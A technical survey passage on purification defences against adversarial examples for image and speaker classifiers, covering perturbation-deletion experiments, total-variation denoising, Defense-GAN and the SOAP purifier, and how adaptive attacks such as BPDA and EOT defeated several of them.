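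A complete PGD perturbation did more damage than a complete FGSM one, but deleting part of the perturbation weakened PGD more. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the perturbations. FGSM changes every value by the full budget, while PGD can change many values by less, so the same share of an FGSM perturbation is a larger disturbance.

Another of their tables provides a check on these results. FGSM takes its signs from the clean image, so the perturbation at ε = 1 is the one at ε = 8 shrunk by 87.5%. On a separate set of 1,000 photographs, undefended accuracy under FGSM was 10.9% at ε = 8, 9.6% at ε = 4, 11.0% at ε = 2 and 16.4% at ε = 1. Shrinking the whole perturbation by 87.5% therefore had about the same effect as deleting a random 80% of it. Most images regain their correct labels only when the remaining perturbation averages well below one grey level. Deleting 80% at ε =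 1 leaves an average of 0.2 grey levels and gave an accuracy of roughly 50%. A defender would have to delete 97.5% of an ε = 8 perturbation to reach the same average.

### Why partial removal acts as a threshold

A linear classifier shows why so much deletion can achieve so little. Suppose that it multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and gives the right label whenever the total score is positive. The clean photograph scores 1, which is its margin M. A sign attack with budget ε pushes every value in the harmful direction. If the defender then deletes a share d of the perturbation, the score is

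score = M − (1 − d) · ε · ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here about 150.5. At 8/255 the attack lowers the score by 4.72, from 1 to −3.72. Deleting half of the perturbation brings the score up to −1.36, and deleting three quarters brings it to −0.18. Both scores still give the wrong label. At 80% the score is +0.06 and the label is right again. The score improves steadily with every value deleted, but the label changes only once, when d passes 1 − M/(ε‖w‖₁).

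| Attack budget | Fall in the score | Share to delete before the label returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.59 | none, because the label never changed |
| 2/255 | 1.18 | 15% |
| 4/255 | 2.36 | 58% |
| 8/255 | 4.72 | 79% |
| 16/255 | 9.44 | 89% |

In every row, the same amount of perturbation can remain, about 1.7 grey levels per value. A stronger attack goes further past the decision boundary, so the defender has to remove more of it before the prediction changes back. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general rule for linear classifiers that a step of 2M/‖w‖₁ on every value changes a score of M to −M. Half that step brings the score to zero, and here that is the same 1.7 grey levels.

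If every value instead moves up or down by eight grey levels at random, the score typically changes by only 0.01. The two shifts differ by a factor of about 388, the square root of the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports a gap of that order for real classifiers, including a deep network on ImageNet. This is why Gaussian noise on clean photographs did no harm in the deletion experiment, while a fifth of an FGSM perturbation still caused most of them to be misclassified.

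Photographs also differ in their margins. At 8/255, a photograph with a margin of 2 regains its correct label after 58% of the perturbation is deleted, while one with a margin of 0.5 needs 89%. Average accuracy therefore stays flat until much of the perturbation is gone, then climbs as more images regain their labels. ResNet-152 evidently tolerates so little remaining perturbation that even 80% deletion at ε = 8 falls on the flat part of the curve. The pixel guided denoiser, whose slope was below 1, may have failed at ε = 16 for the same reason.

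The linear example also puts numbers on the purification budget. Suppose a projected gradient purifier moves every value by β grey levels and gets the direction right for a share p of them. The right moves cancel part of the attack and the wrong ones add to it, so the share of the attack that remains is

1 − (β/ε) · (2p − 1)

With β = ε = 8, the purifier must choose the right direction for about 89% of the values to restore the original label. If it guesses at random, p is 50% and the full effect of the perturbation remains. Even a purifier that is always right needs a budget of at least 6.3 grey levels. These figures assume equal weights and a linear score, but they show how hard the task is for a purifier whose loss is only loosely related to the classifier's.

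### The same share, different results

The size of the deleted share matters less than what it contains. Niu and colleagues split each PGD perturbation with a wavelet transform, which turns an image into four bands at half the width and height. LL holds the coarse averages, LH the horizontal detail, HL the vertical detail and HH the diagonal detail. They deleted bands from the perturbation, reassembled the rest and added it back to the photograph, with these accuracies:

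| Bands deleted | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 2% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| LH | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| HL | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| HH | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| LL, LH and HL together | 70% | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Deleting any one band left the attack almost intact. Deleting every band except HH brought accuracy to within nine points of its clean level, even at ε = 8. Deleting the three detail bands and keeping only LL still left a strong attack, although this also removed three of the four bands.

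Niu and colleagues conclude that a defence should treat high and low frequencies together. The table supports only the narrower claim that diagonal detail (the HH band) contributed little to these particular attacks. A filter that removes only the finest grain may therefore remove the least harmful part of the perturbation. But the attacker did not know that any bands would be deleted, and so had no reason to concentrate on HH. An attack optimised for that band alone could be much stronger than the part of these perturbations that fell within it.

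The team also tried deleting parts of the perturbation in an autoencoder's code. They encoded the clean and the attacked photograph, took the difference between the two codes, and set random parts of it to zero. Against PGD, removing a quarter of the difference brought essentially no improvement, while removing 75% raised accuracy to about 48%. Against FGSM at ε = 2, removing 80% raised it by 25.9 points. The 48% is not evidence that working on codes is better than deleting pixel changes, because the 17% from deleting pixel changes was against FGSM, which is harder to weaken by deletion.

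Real purifiers process the whole attacked image instead of deleting random values, so they change the photograph as well as the perturbation. This can still work better than exact removal of a large share of the perturbation. In the 1,000-photograph test, JPEG compression reached 22.3% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 8, while exact deletion of 80% of the perturbation reached 17%. JPEG uses no information about the perturbation, and it lowers clean accuracy to 75.1%. The team's own defence, which compresses both high and low frequencies inside a network, reached 37.3% against FGSM and 53.7% against PGD at the same budget, with 70% on clean images.

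These attacks were evidently computed against the bare ResNet-152, because an adversarially trained network in the same table dropped only from 45.4% to 44.8% under PGD at ε = 8. Niu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on their compressor. At ε = 4 it left accuracy at 58.7%, practically the same as the 59.0% under oblivious PGD. This is suspicious, because an attack that takes the defence into account should be more effective. The attack aimed at randomly chosen labels, which is harder than causing any error. The compressor also pushes most of its values to the ends of a tanh function, where gradients almost vanish.

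### Thresholds in a deep network

A threshold exists if the label changes once as the perturbation grows and then stays changed, which is a weaker condition than full linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues tracked a network's ten class scores for one handwritten digit as they increased ε along the FGSM direction. The scores were piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε.

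Other evidence fits the linear explanation less well. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every point at which a network bends along a straight line between two inputs. On several networks they found more bending along the FGSM direction than along random ones, and they reject the assumption behind the linear explanation. The ResNet-152 figures also depart slightly from linear behaviour. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 9.6% at ε = 4 to 10.9% at ε = 8, so at least 13 of the 1,000 photographs regained their correct label as the perturbation doubled, which cannot happen in a linear classifier with two classes.

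*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) provides the best test of the threshold account on a deep network. Liu and Wei studied purifiers that use a diffusion model to clean CIFAR-10 images, and found that purification moved the attacked images even farther from the clean originals. In one configuration, PGD at 8/255 moved images an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals, and purification increased that distance to 3.64.

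Most of that distance comes from the random noise that the purifier uses. Liu and Wei therefore fixed the random draws, which turns the purifier into an ordinary function f. The purified clean image f(x) then serves as the reference point in place of the clean image x, and the share of a perturbation η that survives is

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

The share of the perturbation that survived purification was estimated using random noise of the same size as the attack. An adaptive PGD attack then targeted the purifier and classifier together, using the same fixed random draws. Robust accuracy was 0.1% when 55% of the perturbation survived, 1.0% at 42%, 8.6% at 30%, 23.7% at 23% and 35.3% at 20%. Across three types of diffusion sampler and five noise settings, the results fell on a single S-shaped curve, which was flat at first and became steep once about four fifths of the perturbation had been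 removed.

To explain the curve, Liu and Wei searched for the smallest perturbation of each test image that fools the classifier without a purifier, and took its size as the image's threshold. The thresholds formed a bell-shaped distribution, plus a group at zero for images that the classifier already gets wrong. A purifier should protect an image if the perturbation left after purification is smaller than the image's threshold. From this they predicted robust accuracies of 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6% for the three samplers at one noise setting, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The first two predictions are too high, perhaps because an attacker can find directions in which the purifier removes less of a perturbation than it would of random noise.

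In practice, an attacker would not know the random draws. When Liu and Wei left the draws random and attacked with EOT, accuracy was 59.3% instead of 23.7%. They attribute the difference to the attacker targeting the perturbation less accurately, so the S-curve describes the purifier's effect on the perturbation without the extra protection from randomness.

In a further experiment they kept the length of the perturbation fixed and changed its direction. For each of 1,000 images, they blended the PGD direction for the bare classifier with 100 random ones and raised the share of PGD step by step. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% as that share rose by only about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation can thus lose much of its effect without shrinking if it turns far enough from the attacker's direction.

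### Removal and attack success measured separately

*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured both how much of the perturbation was left and whether the attack still worked. The target was a speaker verification system, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The system's equal error rate is its error rate at the decision threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, and a value near 50% means the system does no better than chance.

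The attack was the momentum version of iterative FGSM, computed on the verification network alone. For male speakers, the results were as follows.

| Recording | Mean squared error | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.21% |
| Attacked, untreated | 22.67 | 56.74% |
| With Gaussian noise added | 138.93 | 13.03% |
| After median smoothing | 1,388.98 | 38.66% |
| After a denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 22.38 | 56.63% |
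| After a denoiser trained on this attack | 9.78 | 30.67% |

Added noise increased the recording's squared error sixfold, yet it was the most effective treatment in the table. The denoiser trained on examples of this attack removed 57% of the squared error, but the error rate stayed above 30%. The 57% figure somewhat overstates the improvement, since the typical size of the disturbance fell by only about 34%.

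The linear example can explain the denoiser's weak result but not why the noise worked. Random noise barely moves a linear classifier's score, so it could not undo an attack. Liu and Wei likewise infer from their image experiments that small Gaussian noise rarely moves an image out of an adversarial region. In the speech test, however, the noise was more than twice the size of the attack, and the verification network's response to the two together is evidently not the sum of its responses to each.

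Chen and colleagues also used a network that generates perturbations in a single pass. Removing 12% of the squared error improved verification nearly as much as removing 98%. A remover trained separately on the network's output cut the squared error only from 14.72 to 12.97, yet the equal error rate for male speakers dropped from 23.99% to 1.53%. A remover trained together with the generator, an arrangement suited to people who want to disguise a voice and restore it later, cut the squared error from 17.45 to 0.28 and the equal error rate from 18.62% to 1.21%.

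## Total-variation denoising and projection onto a generator's images

Unlike Niu and colleagues, a real defender does not know the perturbation and must rely on a prior, an assumption about what clean images look like. Two defences presented at the same 2018 conference each express a prior as an optimisation problem and solve it separately for every input. One assumes that photographs are mostly smooth, and the other that a clean image resembles something a trained generator can produce.

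### Smoothing that keeps edges

Total-variation denoising is older than deep learning. Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi proposed it in 1992 to remove random noise. Given a received image f, it finds the image u that minimises

½ · ‖u − f‖² + w · TV(u)

The first term measures fidelity by the squared distance from the received image. The second measures roughness by the total variation TV(u), the sum of the jumps between neighbouring pixels. The smoothness weight w sets the trade-off between the two.

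Earlier methods penalised the squares of the jumps, which favours blur. The penalty for a single edge of 100 grey levels is 100² = 10,000, while the penalty for a ramp of ten steps of 10 is only 1,000. Under total variation the penalty is 100 for both, so a sharp edge is penalised no more than a gradual one.

The size of a jump has no derivative at zero, and the method tends to produce jumps of size zero, so ordinary gradient descent on the pixels works badly. The size of a jump d equals the largest value of q · d for any q between −1 and 1. In 2004, Antonin Chambolle used this to give every jump its own q and optimise these auxiliary numbers instead of the pixels. The new objective is smooth and the only constraint is the range of q, which suits projected gradient descent. *Fast Gradient-Based Algorithms for Constrained Total Variation Image Denoising and Deblurring Problems* (Beck and Teboulle,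 2009) sets out this projected gradient method and a faster variant.

Two neighbouring pixels with the values 100 and 110 are enough to show an update. There is one jump, so there is one q, and it starts at 0. Each update has three parts:

1. Compute the current pixels, which are 100 + wq and 110 − wq.
2. Divide the jump between them by 8w and add the result to q.
3. Clip q to the range from −1 to 1.

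The divisor 8w follows from a bound on how fast the gradient can change, which *A Complex Constrained Total Variation Image Denoising Algorithm* (2021) restates. With w = 3, the first update adds 10/24 to q, and the pixels move to 101.25 and 108.75. The next two updates raise q to 0.73 and then 0.96. The fourth raises it to 1.14, clipping reduces it to 1, and the pixels settle at 103 and 107. With w = 8, q settles at 0.625, below the limit, and both pixels become 105. For an isolated pair like this one, the method flattens any jump of up to 2w and shrinks a larger one by 2w.

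In a full image each pixel has two auxiliary numbers, one for each direction, and the projection shortens the pair to length 1 if it is longer. This restricts the pixels only indirectly, unlike the projection in projected gradient purification. Each pixel has at most four neighbours, and each neighbour can shift it by at most the smoothness weight w, so no pixel moves by more than 4w. The weight therefore also acts as a loose purification budget.

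The faster variant starts each step from a combination of the two previous results. The bound on its error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k², compared with 1/k for the plain method. In one small test by Beck and Teboulle, it needed 25 steps to reach the value that the plain method reached in 100.

### Choosing the smoothness weight

Duran, Coll and Sbert (2013), in *Chambolle’s Projection Algorithm for Total Variation Denoising*, show how the weight affects the denoising of a greyscale photograph with Gaussian noise of about 20 grey levels. Their parameter multiplies the fidelity term, so its inverse is the w used here. At w = 10, some noise remained and the typical error was 8.5 grey levels. The error was lowest, at 7.2, when w = 19. At w = 100, the picture was visibly blurred and the error rose to 12.0. Even at a well-chosen weight, the method loses fine detail. It blurred the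 stripes of a bar code in a colour photograph, because thin stripes and noise both consist of closely spaced jumps. It also tends to turn smooth gradients into flat steps with false edges between them.

The usual method sets the weight from the noise level, which a defender does not know. Fadili and Peyré instead project onto the set of images whose total variation stays below a fixed bound, but this requires choosing the bound.

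### Half the pixels and a smoothness penalty

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried total-variation denoising as a defence on ImageNet and added a random mask. For every input, the defence keeps each pixel value with a probability of one half. It then looks for the image z that minimises

‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + 0.03 · TV(z)

Here x is the received image, X is 1 for a kept value and 0 for a dropped one, and ⊙ multiplies value by value. (The published formula uses 1 − X instead of X, which is equivalent when the mask keeps half the values.) Only the smoothness term determines the dropped values, so the defence fills them in from their surroundings.

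Guo and colleagues solved this with the split Bregman method, which treats the jumps as a separate variable and alternates between updating the jumps and updating the image. Because they did not use projected gradient descent, their results test the smoothness prior and the mask but provide little evidence about gradient steps.

The attack budget is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image. For a picture with a typical value of half full brightness, a budget of 0.06 corresponds to a change of about eight grey levels per value. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76% of clean photographs correctly. With the denoiser placed before it, accuracy was 30–40% under four kinds of attack. Averaging the predictions over 30 random crops, without denoising, gave 40–60%.

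Guo and colleagues suspected that the classifier was making errors because denoising had changed how the images looked. They retrained it on denoised photographs, then computed new attacks on the retrained network. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 0.06, with residual attack success in brackets. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

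| Attack | Total-variation denoising | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 80.3 |
| FGSM | 31.4 (52.7) | 69.2 (13.9) |
| Iterative FGSM | 41.0 (38.2) | 5.1 (93.7) |
| DeepFool | 44.7 (32.6) | 1.8 (97.7) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.4 (27.0) | 22.2 (72.3) |

The two columns are not directly comparable, although the denoiser scores far better against the three iterative attacks. The attacker had full knowledge of the adversarially trained system, which was also a different and larger network, whereas the attacks on the denoised system were oblivious to the denoiser. This may also explain why the crudest attack did the most damage to the denoised system. An iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to one network, so a modest change to the image can stop it from working.

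### Searching a generator's codes

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained their generator G as one half of a generative adversarial network, in which it learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The search for the code z whose image best matches the received image x takes ordinary gradient steps:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₜ) − x‖²

Here η is the step size. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so the defence repeats it from several random codes and gives the classifier the resulting image that is closest to the input. The standard setting was 200 steps from each of ten starting codes, which took about 0.7 seconds per image on one graphics card. Samangouei and colleagues call the search a projection because it approximates the nearest image the generator can make. The search uses no clipping and no purification budget, so the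 result may lie any distance from the input.

Most of their tests used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The digits are nearly black and white, so they remain legible under an attack budget of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels. With 400 steps, accuracy against FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute network was 98.6% at a budget of 0.1 and 93.1% at 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 51.3% between the same two budgets.

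The number of steps turned out to matter in two opposite ways. These are the MNIST figures for ten starting codes and a budget of 0.3:

| Steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Residual attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 8.0% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 8.9% |

Clean accuracy kept rising because a longer search reproduces the digit more faithfully, but beyond a certain point the search also starts to reproduce the perturbation. The number of starting codes mattered even more. With 100 steps, clean accuracy was 70.4% from one starting code and 99.7% from twenty.

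### Lost detail and surviving perturbation

Both defences can go wrong in two ways, and a short identity separates them. If P is the purifier, x the clean image and δ the perturbation, the error in the purified image is

P(x + δ) − x = [P(x) − x] + [P(x + δ) − P(x)]

The term P(x) − x is the damage to a clean image when the prior cannot represent that image. The term P(x + δ) − P(x) is the part of the perturbation that remains after applying P.

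The two-pixel denoiser with w = 8 shows both. At an edge between the values 50 and 200, the denoiser alone changes them to 58 and 192, an error of 8 on each side. If an attacker has already shifted the values to 58 and 192, the denoiser returns 66 and 184. The perturbation survives in full, and the denoiser doubles the error to 16. In a flat area, the outcome depends on the pattern. If the attacker changes 100 and 100 to 108 and 92, the denoiser restores them exactly, but if both become 108, there is no jump to remove and the denoiser leaves them unchanged. An attacker who knows about the smoothness prior can therefore look for smooth perturbations or place perturbations along edges.

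On varied photographs, the main obstacle to using a generator is the damage it does to clean images. Samangouei and colleagues reported no results for CIFAR-10. In their most demanding test, telling men from women in centred photographs of faces, accuracy stayed between 90% and 93% under FGSM and its randomised version but fell to 75–82% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They argue that clean images pass through almost unchanged if the generator has enough capacity to represent the data, and they concede that the defence depends on this.

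Measurements of similar generators suggest how far that assumption is from the truth. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2017) used the same kind of search and recovered images almost perfectly when the generator itself had produced them, so the optimisation was not the main problem. On real test images, the average error per pixel was 0.005 for digits and 0.020 for faces. If these are mean squared errors, as the definition implies, both correspond to a typical error of about 18 grey levels after adjusting for their different pixel scales. A black-and-white digit is still readable with an error of that size, but in a colour photograph it is more than twice the usual attack budget of 8/255.

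CIFAR-10 should be even harder than faces because it mixes animals and vehicles in many poses and settings. In a comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) found that Defense-GAN's reconstructions lost the features needed for classification, to the point that people could not recognise the object.

A more flexible generator would reduce this damage. *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing* (2021) gets closer reconstructions by removing the generator's first layers and searching over the larger representation that the remaining layers take as input. In a defence, however, every additional degree of freedom that helps to reproduce a photograph may also help to reproduce the perturbation.

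### Both defences under adaptive attack

Guo and colleagues had argued that a strong defence should be random and hard to differentiate through. Athalye and colleagues handled the randomness by averaging gradients over many random masks (EOT), and the differentiation problem by replacing the denoiser with the identity in the backward pass (BPDA). At a budget of 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, the strongest of the original defences had kept more than 60% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced similar results with Inception v3. Their attack then reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time.

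Athalye and colleagues give the typical change per value under that budget as 0.05 in their text and 0.005 in their summary of results. Only 0.005 fits a relative budget of 0.01, because 0.05 would require an image five times brighter than white. The attack therefore needed changes of about 1.3 grey levels, roughly a sixth of those in the table above.

Defense-GAN's published results already gave reason for caution. For the same MNIST classifier and FGSM budget, accuracy was 91–93% when the attacker used a substitute network and 98.8% when the attacker knew everything. More knowledge cannot make the best available attack weaker, so the better-informed attacker, who differentiated through all 200 steps of the search, must have been following bad gradients. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a symptom of a defence that only hides its gradients.

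They avoided the search by choosing adversarial examples from the generator's own images. They started from the code whose image was closest to a clean digit and adjusted it until G(z) fooled the classifier while staying near the original. This worked for every digit, and the perturbations were on average only 1.46 times as long as those needed without a defence. A perfect projection would return such an image unchanged, because the generator can produce it, so in principle the defence has an accuracy of 0%.

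The real Defense-GAN resisted this attack because its search is imperfect. Given an image that the generator can produce exactly, it often returns a slightly different one, and the difference was enough to restore the correct label. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 55%, with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 4.0, or about 36 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly over the image. Defense-GAN was the one defence in their study that they only partly circumvented.

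They had more success attacking PixelDefend, which applies a similar idea to CIFAR-10. It uses a network that estimates the probability of an image pixel by pixel, and searches for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. That distance is its purification budget, and it does not have to compress a photograph into a short code. Its reported accuracy was 46% at 8/255, which BPDA reduced to 9%.

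The 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) contains an attack that also lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy from 55%. The attack again searched among the generator's images, but allowed for the imprecise projection. At each step, it added random displacements of a fixed length to G(z) and averaged the attacker's objective over them. The search therefore favoured images that the classifier would still get wrong after a small shift in any direction, including whatever shift the defence introduced. Within the same perturbation limit of 4.0, accuracy fell to 3%, or to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended.

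## Descending a self-supervised loss: the SOAP purifier

SOAP (Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification), which Shi and colleagues presented at ICLR 2021, purifies each input using the same kind of signed steps on the pixels as the PGD attack. It is one of the most literal examples of projected gradient purification in the literature. Total-variation denoising and Defense-GAN also solve an optimisation problem for every input, but they don't use these steps. Against attacks computed on the classifier alone, SOAP raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from almost zero to 51%. A year later, Croce and colleagues attacked the purifier and classifier together and reduced that accuracy to 3.7%.

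### The attack and the purifier, line by line

A SOAP network has three parts. An encoder f turns the image into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it. A classifier g reads the label from that representation, and an auxiliary network h uses the same representation for a side task that needs no label. Training adjusts all three parts at once to minimise

L_cls(g(f(x)), y) + α · L_aux(h(f(x)))

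where L_cls is the usual classification loss, L_aux is the loss on the side task and α sets the balance between them. After training the weights stay fixed, and the purifier lowers L_aux by changing the pixels.

Shi and colleagues wrote the purifier as the PGD attack with a few changes. Here δ is the accumulated change to the image, γ the step size, ε_adv the attack budget and ε_pfy the purification budget.

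| | PGD attack | SOAP purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | clean image x, true label y | received image x |
| Start | δ = 0 | δ = 0 |
| Loss ℓ | L_cls(g(f(x + δ)), y) | L_aux(h(f(x + δ))) |
| Step | δ ← δ + γ · sign(∇ℓ) | δ ← δ − γ · sign(∇ℓ) |
| Clip to the budget | δ between −ε_adv and ε_adv | δ between −ε_pfy and ε_pfy |
| Clip to the pixel range | x + δ between 0 and 1 | x + δ between 0 and 1 |
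| Output after T steps | attacked image x + δ | purified image x + δ |

The paper's separate formula for the purification step has a plus sign, which would raise the auxiliary loss and damage the image further. This is evidently a misprint, since the algorithm has a minus sign and the text describes gradient descent. With a single step of size ε_pfy, the purifier becomes FGSM with the sign reversed.

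Shi and colleagues initially aim for the purifier to recover the exact clean image, but drop that goal because different clean images can lead to the same attacked one. For example, if the attack budget is eight grey levels, a pixel with a value of 100 could have been 96 or 104 before the attack, and there is no way to tell which from the received image. They instead accept any image within the budget that the classifier labels correctly, and the 2018 ImageNet results support that choice.

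*Adversarial Attacks Are Reversible With Natural Supervision* (2021) reports that attacks on a classifier damage self-supervised objectives as a side effect, which gives some independent support to the premise that an attack also disturbs the side task.

### Three side tasks

A side task is useful only if its loss changes when an attack shifts the representation, has a gradient at every pixel, and takes little compute. Shi and colleagues tried three side tasks.

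For data reconstruction, h is a decoder that rebuilds the image from its representation:

L_aux = ‖x − h(f(x + η))‖²

During training η is Gaussian noise, which makes the task harder, and at test time it is zero. The purifier adjusts the received pixels using only the gradient of the reconstruction error, so the classifier never receives the rebuilt image, unlike in Defense-GAN. Shi and colleagues used reconstruction only on the MNIST digits, because more realistic images are hard to rebuild with an autoencoder.

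Rotation prediction makes four copies of the image, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and h has to say which is which. The training loss is the cross-entropy summed over the copies:

L_aux = −Σ log h(f(x_ω))_ω

Here x_ω is the image turned by the angle ω, and h(·)_ω is the probability that h gives to that angle. Purification budgets chosen with this loss at test time tended to be too small, so the purifier instead uses the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Predicting rotation makes no sense for handwritten digits, because a 0, a 1 or an 8 looks much the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9.

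Label consistency needs no extra network. It compares the classifier's own logits for two altered versions of one image, a₁(x) and a₂(x):

L_aux = ‖g(f(a₁(x))) − g(f(a₂(x)))‖²

In training, both versions come from random flips, random crops and added noise. At test time, one version is the received image and the other is a flipped and cropped copy. Keeping the uncropped image ensures every pixel gets a gradient, and always flipping the copy ensures the two differ enough to be worth comparing.

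This loss resembles the one that trained the logit-guided denoiser in 2018, since both measure a difference between logits. During training, Liao and colleagues could compare the cleaned image with the clean original. A purifier at test time doesn't have the original, so it can only compare the attacked image with another view of itself. If the classifier gives both views the same wrong answer with the same scores, the loss is zero and the purifier has no gradient to follow.

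### A budget for an unknown attack

If an attacker raises a pixel value from 100 to 108, a purifier with a budget of four grey levels can lower it only to 104, so at least half of the perturbation stays. In the earlier linear example, removing half of an eight-level perturbation was not enough to restore the label.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, measured the effect on a later purifier that uses the same signed and clipped steps. Its guiding signal is the similarity between the classifier's features for an image and for a blurred copy, so it needs no side task and no retraining. These are its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255:

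| Purification budget ÷ attack budget | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 34.7% | 65.9% | 70.3% | 69.6% | 67.6% | 66.0% |

Halving the budget from its best value lowered accuracy by 36 points, while doubling it lowered accuracy by four. A defender who has to guess the budget should therefore guess high. Shi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with SOAP. They explain that an overestimate does little harm because they trained their networks on noisy images, so the networks tolerate some of the noise that purification leaves behind.

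ZeroPur sets its purification budget to 1.25 times the attack budget, which assumes that the defender knows the attack budget. SOAP has a way to estimate it. Shi and colleagues plotted the average auxiliary loss after purification against the purification budget. The loss fell steeply at first and then levelled off, with the bend close to the true attack budget or slightly above it. Increasing the purification budget up to the bend lets the purifier undo more of the attack, but increasing it further reduces the loss only a little.

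The defence applies this idea to each image separately. It runs the whole purifier at a range of budgets (eleven, according to Croce and colleagues) and keeps the smallest budget that reaches the lowest auxiliary loss. An unattacked image should already have a low loss, so the defence should choose a small budget and hardly change the image.

On CIFAR the purifier takes five steps of four grey levels each, while the attack it has to undo took twenty steps of two. Shi and colleagues found that a few large steps work better than many small ones, because small steps can get stuck in a local minimum next to the attacked image. Suppose the loss for the pixel at 108 has a shallow dip at 107, rises slightly at 106 and then falls until 100. Steps of one grey level would stop at 107, but a step of four would skip the dip and land on 104, and the next would reach 100.

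Large steps are also imprecise. If the lowest loss for that pixel is at 101, five steps of four levels move it to 104, 100, 104, 100 and 104, leaving it three levels too high. The noise in training is meant to make the network robust to such errors.

### What purification achieved against oblivious attacks

Shi and colleagues' main attacks were oblivious. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with label consistency on CIFAR-10, at an attack budget of 8/255.

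| Purification | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Residual attack success, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.36% | 22.81% | 0.15% | 99.8% |
| Budget with the lowest loss | 84.07% | 51.02% | 51.42% | 38.8% |
| Best budget in hindsight | 94.06% | 59.45% | 62.29% | 33.8% |

Without purification, the network misclassified practically every image attacked with PGD. With purification, it classified more than half of them correctly, and clean accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Of 10,000 test images, the defended system would classify 8,407 correctly when clean and 5,142 under attack, so the attack would still cause 3,265 additional errors.

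For the last row, the experimenters chose the budget for each image with the true label in hand. An image counts as correct there if any of the budgets leads to the right label. No real defender could do this, but the row helps to locate the errors. Out of 10,000 attacked images:

- 5,142 were right at the budget that the loss selected;
- 1,087 were wrong at that budget but right at another;
- 3,771 were wrong at every budget.

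The network misclassifies 1,364 images even when they are clean and unpurified, so at least 2,407 of the 3,771 must be images that the attack flipped and no budget could correct. Those failures come from the loss or from the five steps that follow it. A better choice of budget could have corrected at most 1,087 images, less than half as many.

Even that number is probably too high. On clean images, which have no attack to undo, choosing the amount of purification in hindsight still raised accuracy from the network's own 86.36% to 94.06%. The extra images are ordinary mistakes that some amount of purification happened to correct. Some of the 1,087 were probably corrected by luck too.

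With rotation prediction as the self-supervised task, accuracy under PGD on the same architecture was 38.53% with the selected budget and 39.40% with the best budget chosen in hindsight, so a perfect choice would have added less than a percentage point. Training the network for rotation had also lowered its clean accuracy before any purification, to 73.64%, compared with 90.54% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

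In the plots that Shi and colleagues used to study the budget, purification brought the average auxiliary losses on attacked images back down to about the level of clean images. Yet with label consistency as the auxiliary task, nearly half of the attacked images were still misclassified, so a recovered average loss does not guarantee correct classification.

The pattern was similar in the other experiments. Here "selected" and "hindsight" describe how the budget was chosen. The MNIST attacks had a budget of 0.3.

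| Data and network | Loss | Clean | PGD, no purification | PGD, selected | PGD, hindsight | Residual attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | rotation | 71.97% | 0.47% | 38.53% | 39.40% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28 | consistency | 91.89% | 3.55% | 53.58% | 63.10% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | consistency | 52.91% | 0.01% | 27.55% | 31.82% | 47.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected | reconstruction | 97.56% | 0.58% | 61.88% | 64.76% | 36.6% |
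| MNIST, convolutional | reconstruction | 98.94% | 27.54% | 84.92% | 86.62% | 14.2% |

(Clean accuracy and residual attack success are for the selected budget.)

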